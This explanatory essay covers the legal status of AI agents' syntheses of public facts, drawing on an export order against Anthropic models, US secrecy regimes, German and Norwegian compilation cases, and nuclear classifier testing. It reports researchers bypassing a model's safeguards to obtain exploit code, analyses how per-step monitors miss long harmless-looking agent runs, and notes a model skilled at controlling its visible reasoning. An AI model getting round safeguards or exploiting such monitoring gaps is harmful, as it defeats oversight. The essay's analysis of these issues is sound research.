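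The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models, so others could check its claim. The letter contained no technical evidence against that claim.

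Neither side suggested that the models had reconstructed a government secret. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as already known. The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter did not mention individual outputs or specify which controlled items the models could help someone build. The directive is therefore evidence that the government can switch off a research tool without classifying anything, but it provides little evidence of how officials would treat a particular synthesis.

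On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. According to Digital Policy Alert, it ended the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to Fable for users worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

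As part of that truce, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The classifier limits what the models will do for every user, although the order was about who could use them.

### Is access to a model an export?

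The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the department probably lacked the power to stop foreign nationals inside the United States from using the models. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The bureau itself wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

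The government's best reply is that a rival with ordinary access to Fable could copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on a large number of another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering software. A skilled programmer can partly recover a program's source code from its machine-readable object code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with Fable a deemed export.

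The comparison is persuasive but not decisive. The rule contains an exclusion for object code but none for access to AI models. The government could also argue that distilling a frontier model is easier, or more dangerous, than recovering source code.

The bureau's advisory opinions also support the essay. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover remote access, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

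The essay's suggestion that Fable might fall outside the EAR as widely disseminated software is weaker. Millions of people could use Fable, but Anthropic had not given any of them a copy, a fact the essay's main argument depends on.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company and Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its outputs are "informational materials", which the emergency powers law protects from control.

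The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little to cancel. No ruling on the order's legality appears to have been reported, so whether access to a model is an export remains unsettled.

### Rozenshtein's theory of outputs

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, access to the running model, and the content it produces. The weights fit export law best, but an ordinary user never receives them. Access fits poorly, for the reasons above. He suggests that some outputs could count as "technology" under export law, because the definition covers any information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

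For agents, this theory matters more than the directive does. It does not require the answer to match anything in a government file, and it avoids the argument about release, since the user plainly receives the answer. For the paragraph on engine coatings, officials would have to ask four questions:

1. Is the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item that the EAR cover?
2. Has anyone already published it?
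3. Did it go to a foreign person or leave the country?
4. Does that technology need a licence for that destination, recipient or use?

If the agent copied the coating recipe from a journal, the EAR do not apply. If it combined forty papers into a recipe that none of them contains, the exclusion for published information probably doesn't apply. Rozenshtein's theory therefore applies mainly to new syntheses, and the more original the agent's work is, the more likely it is to need a licence.

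The EAR treat information as published if it is available by subscription to any individual who wants it. An AI company might argue that this covers its agent's answers, since anyone can subscribe and ask the same question. But the provision seems to be about existing publications, and the recipe did not exist until the agent wrote it. A company that refuses some questions or customers would also struggle to claim that its answers are available without restriction.

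The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the June letter did not mention outputs, and that answers nobody has requested yet provide only potential access. Both are good reasons to reject the theory as a defence of the letter, but they do not show that a finished recipe already on a foreign user's screen falls outside the definition of "technology".

The theory would be hard to apply. The EAR were designed for what Tech Policy Press calls "discrete transfers of an identifiable item", but an AI company sends out answers constantly. To license individual answers, the company would have to identify controlled technology and learn each user's nationality before replying. Anthropic could not determine each user's nationality in June. Most companies would probably block risky subjects for everyone, including Americans.

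### Controlled but unclassified government information

Two other categories do not normally bind a private person who never received the material from the government, although they sound as if they might cover an agent's report.

In 1981, Congress added a category called unclassified controlled nuclear information to the Atomic Energy Act. It covers the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security measures that protect them and their materials, and some declassified weapons information. The Secretary of Energy can prohibit unauthorised dissemination of this information if its release would make illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage significantly more likely. Someone who breaks the rules can face a civil penalty even though the information is unclassified.

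The Act does not require the information to come from the government, but the Energy Department's rules apply only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Under those rules, a user whose agent worked out the route of a plant's security fence from satellite photographs would not be covered, but an employee who copied the route from a plant drawing would be. The user's protection comes mostly from the rules, which a future Secretary could try to widen.

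Controlled unclassified information is a much larger category that includes the nuclear one. The Obama administration created it in 2010 to replace a confusing collection of agency labels such as "for official use only". It covers information that the government creates or holds, or that someone else creates or holds on its behalf, if a law or government-wide policy calls for protection. It excludes information that private organisations keep in their own systems, unless it came from the government or they produced it for the government.

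A contractor who runs an agent for an agency may have to protect the agent's report, usually because the contract requires it. A private user who runs the same agent does not have that duty, but other laws may still apply. For example, controlled technology can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even if no agency has ever marked a copy.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can restrict private work more directly. It lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if disclosure would harm national security, even if the inventor has no connection to the government. A user could receive such an order for the coating recipe only after applying to patent it.

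### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers it | Does it reach private synthesis? | Are public sources a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | An official classifies information that the government owns, produced or controls | No, unless the work is for the government | A private user does not need one; an agency can classify its own compilation of public facts |
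| Restricted Data | The subject is nuclear weapons or nuclear materials | Probably, though the need for an official decision is disputed | Not a reliable one |
| EAR | Someone exports or releases controlled technology | Yes | Yes for published facts; probably not for a new conclusion until someone publishes it |
| ITAR | Someone exports or releases technical data about military items | Yes | Yes for facts in the public domain; uncertain for a new conclusion |
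| Unclassified controlled nuclear information | The Energy Department protects government information about nuclear security or design | Not under the present rules | A private user does not need one |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law or policy requires protection of information held by or for the government | No, unless the work is for the government | A private user does not need one |
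| Invention secrecy | The government issues an order on a patent application | Yes, if the user applies for a patent | Not a reliable one |

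## How do other countries treat compilations of public facts?

Courts in Germany and Norway have held that a person can reveal a state secret by combining public facts. West Germany's parliament narrowed its version of this doctrine in 1968, after a scandal over a magazine article. In Norway's best-known case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1982 against two peace researchers who had looked up intelligence stations in the telephone directory.

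### Germany's mosaic doctrine

Under German treason law, information is a state secret if it actually needs to be kept from foreign powers, whether or not anyone has marked it classified (lawyers call this the material concept of secrecy). A judge can therefore rule that a document marked classified was never a state secret, or that papers no official has seen contain one.

Before 1968, German courts applied the "mosaic theory" to compilations. Someone who systematically gathered accessible facts and arranged them into a precise picture of an important part of national defence had produced a new finding, which could itself be a state secret. Under one decision, a militarily useful compilation of details about a long stretch of road could be a state secret, even though any driver could presumably have noted those details.

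The doctrine also filled a gap in the law, because the old offence of working as a foreign agent covered only people seeking state secrets. A spy who collected public facts would have escaped it unless the collection counted as a secret. For intentional treason, prosecutors still had to prove that the accused knew of the danger to the country.

The doctrine went further than the American compilation rule, because a private person's compilation could be secret without any official decision.

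### The Spiegel affair

In October 1962 the weekly magazine Der Spiegel published an article on West Germany's armed forces. Drawing on the results of a NATO exercise, the magazine concluded that the forces were not fully prepared for an attack, and it opposed giving them nuclear weapons. Within a day or so, the federal prosecutor opened a treason investigation. Police began searching the magazine's offices on 26 October and stayed in the Hamburg building for a month. They arrested the publisher, Rudolf Augstein, and several of his colleagues.

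*Der Spiegel* argued that every fact in its article had already appeared in print. The prosecutor had relied on an opinion from a Defence Ministry official, whose methods Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, later described in its *Spiegel-decision* (1966). The official had not looked for earlier publications himself but had asked the ministry's press officer, who had only a small archive. He did not think earlier publication was decisive, because under the mosaic theory the article as a whole was a new secret. He later testified that "even in a thousand advance publications" nobody could have presented the facts in such a condensed and explosive way.

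His reasoning shows that the doctrine was convenient for the government, because if the whole article was a secret, nobody had to establish which of its facts were secret to begin with.

In May 1965 the Federal High Court refused to put Augstein and the responsible editor, Conrad Ahlers, on trial. It thought the magazine might have published some facts that needed to stay secret, but saw no way to prove that the two men had knowingly accepted the risk of doing so. It did not decide whether the mosaic theory applied to the press.

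The constitutional court did not settle the question either. Its eight judges split evenly on the magazine's complaint about the search, so the complaint failed. Four thought the theory might be justified against spies but not against journalists, whose ordinary work is to gather pieces of information, connect them and draw conclusions. The other four considered the issue irrelevant. By their account, 24 of the 41 disputed passages had very probably never appeared before, so the suspicion of treason did not depend on the theory.

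### What parliament changed in 1968

West Germany's parliament rewrote its treason provisions in June 1968. The government's draft had described a state secret as something *known* only to a limited group of people, but a parliamentary committee changed the word to *accessible*. The committee's report, *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform*, by Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues, explains the change using the example of a road. Perhaps only one person knows all the road's details as a collection, but every detail is accessible to anyone who drives along it. The committee meant the new word to exclude the "so-called mosaic secret", which critics had attacked as a threat to ordinary journalism.

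Under the definition, the information must be accessible only to a limited group and must need protection from foreign powers to avert a danger of serious harm to the country's external security. The definition was still essentially the same in 2016, according to the law professor Dietrich in *Rekonstruktion eines Staatsgeheimnisses*.

The committee kept part of the idea. Arndt and colleagues write that work based on open facts can still be a state secret if it results from a creative intellectual act, or if it is an assessment by people with inside knowledge who could not have produced it without knowing a particular secret.

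The exception for insiders would not affect a private user whose agent reads only public pages, but the exception for creative work might. The creative-work exception resembles Quist's distinction between the clerk and the expert. An agent's table of road widths and bridge heights would be a mere compilation, while a new method of defeating a radar system, derived from published physics, would probably count as creative. An inference from scattered clues, such as the date a submarine will sail, falls between the two.

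The committee was presumably thinking of human creativity, but the definition concerns the finding, not who or what produced it. If a defence lawyer argued that software cannot perform a creative intellectual act, the argument would therefore seem weak.

A better argument starts from the word "accessible". Dietrich explains that information stops being secret once anyone can learn its substance by making enquiries. The user could argue that asking a widely available agent a question counts as making enquiries. A court might answer that the committee would hardly have made an exception for creative work if everything people could derive from open facts counted as accessible.

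### Spies, publishers and private discoveries

Under the 1968 law, the consequences also depend on what a person does with the information.

| What the person does | Section of the Criminal Code | Does a compilation of public facts count? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a state secret to a foreign power, or publishes it in order to harm Germany or help a foreign power | § 94 | No, unless one of the two exceptions applies |
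| Publishes a state secret without that aim | § 95 | No, unless an exception applies and an official body is keeping the information secret |
| Works against Germany for a foreign intelligence service | § 99 | Yes |

Arndt and colleagues explain that Section 99 made the mosaic theory unnecessary. Parliament accepted that modern intelligence services study a country's whole potential, including publicly available information, and made it an offence to help them whether or not the material is secret. A user who had an agent compile a report from German newspapers for such a service could therefore commit a crime, even if any journalist could lawfully print the same report.

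Heine might have done worse under this provision than in the American courts, because his use of open sources would not have been a defence. But a German prosecutor would have had to show that he was working for an intelligence service and not just for Volkswagen.

Section 95 restricts private discoveries less than American nuclear law does. The committee added the requirement of official secrecy because it wanted to punish publishers and officials only if the state had done its part to protect the secret. The section therefore does not cover private inventions unknown to the authorities, since nobody can be keeping them secret. Someone in Germany whose agent worked out an entirely new process could publish it without committing this offence, although the committee noted that patent law restricted applications abroad. This exclusion would not apply if the agent had instead reconstructed something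 that a ministry was already keeping secret.

The 1968 law largely ended the mosaic doctrine for journalists and independent researchers, but replaced it with a broader offence for people who work for foreign intelligence services.

### How much has to be public already?

The legal analysis of a later German case is also useful for understanding synthesis, although the case concerned leaked documents. In 2015 two bloggers at the website netzpolitik.org published extracts from classified papers of the domestic intelligence service. One paper was part of the service's 2013 budget plan, and the other described a new unit for monitoring the internet. The federal prosecutor investigated the bloggers. On 4 August the justice minister asked the president to retire the prosecutor, and within days the authorities dropped the case.

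Dietrich compared both documents with what was already public. News reports had revealed that the service wanted new technology because it could no longer analyse its data by hand, and its own annual report had described the threats it faced. The budget plan added that the service needed a modern computer network. He reasoned that this followed logically from the published facts and had no information value of its own, and he concluded that the extract was no longer a state secret.

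By that reasoning, an agent's conclusion is safe if it follows directly from published facts. Dietrich needed only one short step of reasoning, and it is harder to say how many steps a conclusion can take before it acquires some information value.

He reached a different conclusion on the internet unit. An earlier newspaper article had covered the plan only superficially and left out the detailed staffing of each section, so that part could still count as secret.

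Most German legal writers, he reports, also hold that a vague report does not end secrecy if readers cannot tell whether it is authentic. Someone who later confirms the report with official sources or solid evidence can still betray a secret. Judge Warren took a similar view of the press articles about the hydrogen bomb. A user in Germany would therefore take a greater risk by having an agent confirm one of several rumours than by having it list them.

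### Norway's jigsaw case

In 1979 Nils Petter Gleditsch, a Norwegian, and Owen Wilkes, a New Zealander, published a report on US-financed electronic intelligence gathering in Norway. Both worked for the Peace Research Institute, Oslo, which had state support. They said the stations involved could give early warning of Soviet missile launches, according to The Press' *New Zealander in a Norwegian spy trial* (1981).

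The researchers found some stations in the Norwegian telephone directory under "defense radio posts", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies* (1981). They traced others through trade union records. Wilkes explained that all defence workers belonged to a union, so 50 union members in a remote fishing village meant another station. The researchers only had to compile the directory entries, but they had to infer locations from the union records, which did not mention intelligence stations. They spent three years on this work. An agent could match the same two sets of records much faster if both were online.

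Prosecutors charged them under articles 90 and 91 of the penal code, which covered possessing and publishing secrets, including the location and equipment of military installations. When the trial opened in Oslo in May 1981, the court kept the indictment secret. Legal experts said that publishing it would reveal what the two men were accused of revealing, according to the New Zealand newspaper report *Chch man pleads not guilty in Oslo*. Their lawyer, Ole Jacob Bae, called this absurd and told the court that his clients had used only open sources, such as telephone books and government white papers.

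The courts convicted them anyway under what Norwegians call the jigsaw doctrine, reasoning that they had revealed a secret by assembling public pieces into a complete picture. Under Norwegian law, freedom of expression can sometimes justify such a disclosure. The Supreme Court considered this when it heard the case in February 1982, but did not acquit them. The Press (1982) reported that the first court had given each man six months' probation, a fine of 10,000 kroner and a similar amount in costs. Gleditsch (2015), in *Surveillance Under Control?*, describes the final outcome as a fine and a suspended prison sentence.

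The sentences were light for a national security case, which suggests that the judges did not regard the men as spies. But the doctrine behind the sentences was severe, because it applied to researchers who had published their report openly. Under Germany's 1968 law, a mere compilation created legal risk mainly for someone working for a foreign intelligence service.

By Quist's reasoning, the authorities should have removed the stations from the telephone directory if their locations needed protection. Punishing two researchers did not stop foreign intelligence officers from reading the same entries. The government's best reply is that the researchers saved foreign officers the work of checking and connecting the entries. But prosecuting them also made their report more credible, as happened with Morland's article.

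Wilkes was also prosecuted in Sweden, where he had moved to another peace institute. A court sentenced him to six months in jail for gross unauthorised access to secret information on defence installations, and he could still appeal when Coates reported on the case. He had travelled to the sites and photographed them, so the case was not purely about public documents. About 70 peace activists later cycled along his route and photographed the towers from a distance. The police told a journalist that the cyclists were not committing a crime.

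Straffelovkommisjonen's *Rikets sikkerhet* (2003), the report of a government-appointed committee, noted that Norway's article 91 had not changed since 1902 and proposed a new chapter on national security. The 1982 judgment is therefore better evidence of how Norwegian judges reason about compilations than of the law's current wording.

If a court there followed the same reasoning today, a user could not defend a report by showing that the agent had read only public pages. Publishing the report would carry the clearest risk. The charges against Gleditsch and Wilkes also covered possession, so under the old law even keeping an unpublished report might have been risky.

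## How can anyone tell whether an agent's output is classified?

In Norway, Germany and the United States, a user's legal position can depend on whether an agent's conclusion matches something the government is keeping secret. The user normally can't find out, because the officials who know the secret aren't allowed to discuss it.

Outsiders also lack the classification guides that officials use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies must limit access to the Energy Department's guides to people with a need to know, even when the guides are unclassified. A university laboratory testing an agent therefore can't look up which details of a subject are secret.

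### The no-comment rule

If people with access to nuclear secrets see something in the open literature that they think is secret, section 1045.65 of the nuclear rules forbids them to "confirm or expand upon" its classification status or technical accuracy. The stated reason is that a comment can do greater damage by confirming where the information is, that it is classified, or that it is correct.

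For example, suppose a distillery keeps secret how many weeks it ages a liqueur. Ten fan websites give ten different figures, one of which is right. A rival who reads all ten has a one in ten chance of picking it. Then a former employee writes under one post, "Please take this down, it's confidential." The comment contains no figure, but it helps the rival far more than the post did, because it shows that the post's figure is probably the right one.

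Agents make such comments more useful to a rival. An agent can produce a hundred plausible figures in an afternoon, so the rival only needs someone to indicate which one is correct.

The rule refers to the open literature, so it may not cover an unpublished report that a user sends privately to an official. But an official who told the user that a paragraph in the report was accurate would reveal as much as one who confirmed a published claim. The director of classification must answer the public's questions about classification "policies and procedures", but that doesn't oblige the director to review a user's text.

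### What a refusal can reveal

Silence protects a secret only if officials also refuse to comment on wrong answers. If the distillery's staff denied nine of the figures and declined to discuss the tenth, they would reveal that the tenth was correct. The nuclear rule partly avoids this problem because it also covers information that people only suspect is secret.

An automatic filter can give away an answer in the same way. Suppose the distillery's website has a chatbot with a filter that blocks the correct figure 90% of the time and each wrong figure 10% of the time. A customer mentions one of the ten figures and the filter blocks it. The probability that this figure is correct is now

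(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The refusal has raised it from 10% to 50%. If the filter blocked every question about ageing, a refusal would reveal nothing about any figure, but the chatbot would also turn away customers who only wanted to know whether the liqueur was aged at all. A precise filter avoids this but gives away information. It also has to contain the secret, so a government could not give one to a company whose staff lacked clearances.

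### Testing by people who know the answers

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, can check a model's answers against the real ones. It has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024. That April, its experts began red-teaming the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model (deliberately trying to get it to produce something harmful) in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). This let them judge the model without giving the company any secrets.

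After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations as they happen.

Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on artificial prompts, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic generated the prompts from examples the NNSA supplied, and there were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the process.

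Anthropic had to be able to read the indicators, so they presumably don't contain the most sensitive facts. The classifier therefore judges what a conversation is about and where it seems to be heading. Its refusals reveal less than the distillery's, because it would block a wrong weapon design as readily as a right one. But for the same reason, it can't tell whether an answer is classified. A historian could ask an innocent question and get an accurate secret detail without triggering it.

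### Missed cases and false alarms

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures reveal roughly how many harmless prompts there were. If *h* is the harmful share of the test set, and the only errors were missed harmful prompts, then

1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962

so *h* is about 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would be harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 81 would be harmless.

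Eighty-one prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false alarm rate were 3.6%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 81 independent prompts would still be about 5% (0.964⁸¹), so the test can't rule out a rate of about that size.

The difference matters because very few people who ask about nuclear subjects want to build a weapon. Suppose users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects, and 100 of them are real attempts at weapons development. At the tested rate, the classifier catches about 95 and misses five. The number of false alarms depends on the uncertain rate:

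| False alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 36,000 | 0.3% |

Every row is compatible with the published result. Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to show with similar confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 0.01%.

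The result may also somewhat overstate how well the classifier works. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train and to test the classifier, and classifiers usually do better on material similar to their training data.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a portion of real traffic, where it did raise false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic has less evidence that the classifier catches harmful conversations in real use. In its one example, the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

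### What system cards say about nuclear risk

AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model and what they found. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has many pages on biological weapons, with named tests, scores and thresholds, but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks. In that paragraph, Anthropic states that it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own and does not publish the results of the evaluations the NNSA runs. The agency gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance".

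A summary score is useful because it reveals little about which answers are correct. If a model gets 12 of 20 secret questions right, there are 125,970 possible sets of 12 correct answers, and the developer can't tell which set is the real one. But this also means the developer can't tell what to fix, and the public doesn't get the score at all.

Anthropic's later documents mention nuclear weapons less. A March 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The weapons thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also lists only chemical and biological weapons evaluations. This doesn't show that Anthropic stopped testing its models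 on nuclear weapons, since it had never published the results of those tests.

Politics may have interrupted the testing. By early March 2026, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, after a dispute over limits on military use of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It was unclear from the statement whether the nuclear tests would continue. Testing that depends on one agency's willingness to work with one company is fragile, and outsiders who never saw the results would have trouble noticing if it ended.

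### Tests that use harmless stand-ins

A developer without access to classified information can test a model on similar but harmless material. The biological tests in the Opus 4.6 system card show how hard the results are to interpret. One test covers unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of its questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic still considered this only a weak signal. A model that fails such questions probably can't help design a new biological weapon, but nobody knows what score would show that it can.

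An unclassified nuclear physics exam would have the same weakness. Although a low score would be reassuring, a high score would show only that the model knew physics, as Livermore's recruits did before they started.

Experts can disagree even when they are free to discuss what they know. Three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers in the chemical and biological tests also found errors of scale and figures that "proved to be guesses". People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

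Researchers could get better evidence by testing agents on newly declassified documents. Suppose a government declassifies a set of old documents in September 2026. Mythos 5.1's training data ends in June 2026, so it can't have learned the contents from the release. Researchers could give an agent running on Mythos 5.1 only pages published before September, ask it questions the documents answer, and check its conclusions against them to measure how often it was right and how often it was confidently wrong.

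The test would be limited because some of the documents might have leaked earlier. Officials also tend to release the secrets that matter least, so a good result on 1970s trade negotiations would not show that an agent could work out a current weapon design. But anyone could repeat the test without needing someone with a clearance to comment.

### The classified benchmark for hacking

A government can also write secret test questions and run them on many companies' models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials may share the assessments with developers as appropriate.

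The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The benchmark measures a model's ability to attack computers, so it won't show whether a particular report is classified. Outsiders can also check many of the answers in this field. If a model writes a program to break into a test computer, anyone can run it and see whether it works. Keeping such a benchmark secret therefore mainly protects the questions and the government's view of what is dangerous. In a benchmark on nuclear topics, the correct answers would be secret too.

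On the nuclear side, President Biden had already issued a national security memorandum in October 2024 that called on the Energy Department to carry out classified tests of AI models, as Axios reported the following month. A nuclear benchmark could follow the same plan as the one for hacking, with the questions and answers staying in a classified facility and the developer getting a score. It would show whether a model tended to produce secrets, but it wouldn't help a user determine whether a particular paragraph was classified.

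### Machines that sort documents

Governments have a related problem with their own files, because they have far more documents than their staff can review. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) tested whether software could tell which documents officials had classified.

Researchers used nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s, which officials had originally marked as Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified. They trained a combination of seven algorithms on some of the cables and tested it on the rest. The algorithms used each cable's word counts and details such as its subject line, keywords, sender and recipient.

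The software found 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. A false positive rate is usually the share of harmless items that a system flags, but Souza and colleagues' definitions suggest that they meant the share of flagged cables that were unclassified. That share would be much higher on the public internet because secrets are very rare there, which is also why even a good nuclear classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

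The software had learned which subjects and people officials treated as secret. Arms control negotiators and the embassies in Cairo and Tel Aviv sent unusually many secret cables, while fewer than 1% of cables with keywords such as "music" and "meats" were secret. Using only the names of the sender and recipient, the software found 95% of the restricted cables, but a third of the cables it flagged were not restricted. An agent's report has no diplomatic sender or recipient, so a tool like this would have to rely mostly on the report's words. It could recognise that a report was about arms negotiations, but could not determine whether the report gave the real negotiating position.

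The software could miss text that was sensitive only because of facts not stated in it, such as a routine travel booking for someone on a secret mission. A modern language model would interpret the booking much better than a program that counts words, but it would still need information about the mission to flag the booking as sensitive.

The officials had also made mistakes. Among the cables labelled unclassified that the software rated most likely to be secret, Souza and colleagues found hundreds with the wrong label, including a report on Japanese sensitivity about American inspections of nuclear facilities. Inconsistent labels limit how accurate software trained on them can be. In 2016 the researchers knew of no controlled experiment on how much officials agree about what should be classified, so nobody could say how accurate a person would be.

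Souza and colleagues proposed software that would suggest a classification for each new message and let the writer override it. For nuclear secrets, the rules in force in August 2026 leave the decision to trained people, who must work from approved guides in subjects they know. Agencies must periodically check a sample of these decisions for accuracy. Software could help a reviewer find the right page of a guide or put the most worrying documents first, but the reviewer remains responsible for the result.

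### Judging a long run of harmless steps

Agents are harder to monitor than cables because the sensitive information may not appear in any single step. Suppose an agent opens 2,000 pages to work out when a submarine will leave a shipyard. It reads tide tables, job advertisements and notices about road closures. A monitor that judges each step separately has no grounds to flag any of them.

The same monitor would also raise false alarms on innocent work. If it wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a harmless run of 2,000 is

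1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

It could therefore miss the submarine and interrupt most long projects on the history of railways.

Reviewing the finished report works better than reviewing its sources, because a sentence that gives a submarine's departure date is obviously about military movements, even if the tide table behind it is not. A language model could flag that sentence without access to secret information. But it couldn't determine whether the date was right or whether the navy was keeping it secret, and an American court might need to know both.

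A monitor could also look for patterns across the whole run. Anthropic has a similar system that summarises flagged conversations together, and the added context helped it clear people who were discussing the news. Context could, in principle, also reveal that a series of harmless searches was leading towards a secret, but this system only receives conversations that a classifier has already flagged, so it would miss a run with no suspicious step. Its success with news discussions is also little evidence that it would detect a hidden pattern.

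Reading the agent's written reasoning might help, since it often includes the reason for requesting a page. But this reasoning is not fully reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Unlike a company's monitor, software inside an agency can compare the finished report with the classification guides. If it found a match, a trained reviewer could decide how to mark the report. The agency would have to keep the software's warnings as secret as the guides, because a warning next to the correct date would confirm that date.

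## Does cheap synthesis weaken or strengthen the case for secrecy?

If an agent can work out a government secret from public pages in an afternoon, officials might decide that the secret is no longer worth keeping, or they might start protecting the pages. American officials faced a similar choice in 1945 when deciding what to publish about the wartime atomic bomb project. They asked, among other things, how much work an outsider would need to do to discover the same information.

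### The case for releasing what others can find

Secrecy restricts a country's own scientists as well as its rivals. If a rival can work something out alone, keeping it secret mostly hinders the country's own scientists. In *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, Quist describes how secrecy slows a classified programme because new staff wait for clearances, fewer colleagues can check the work, and good researchers are harder to recruit.

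Secrecy also costs money. In one purchase, a contractor with cleared staff charged about $1,800 per unit, while a contractor without them charged $854 or less. One Defense Department organisation paid ten times as much to ship classified hardware as unclassified hardware. These are isolated examples from decades ago, and Quist found little information for estimating the total cost.

The scientists who wrote the first American declassification policy shared some of these doubts. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist quotes the 1945 report of the Tolman Committee, whose members included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. The committee was not convinced that concealing science could contribute to national security in the long term. It saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected such control to weaken the country badly after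 about twenty years. In August 1946, four senior reviewers wrote that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

The committee was more willing to release information that outsiders could readily obtain "by theory or minor experimentation", but it decided against using "information that cannot be kept secret" as a criterion. A secret that will come out eventually may still be worth protecting for a few years, but secrecy causes almost no delay if anyone's agent can reliably derive the information today.

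### The case for protecting the finished report

Secrecy forces even a capable adversary to do the work itself. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission withheld some reactor data for this reason. It accepted "a measure of slowdown in our own progress" to make unfriendly nations do their own research. Quist also cites a 1970s estimate that a country that knew which approach had worked could have developed a type of warhead for about $2 million, when it had cost the United States about $10 million.

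The delay that secrecy causes can matter more than the cost it adds. Quist reports a view that secrecy and other measures slowed uranium enrichment in Brazil and South Africa, giving opponents of nuclear weapons there more time to gain power and end the programmes.

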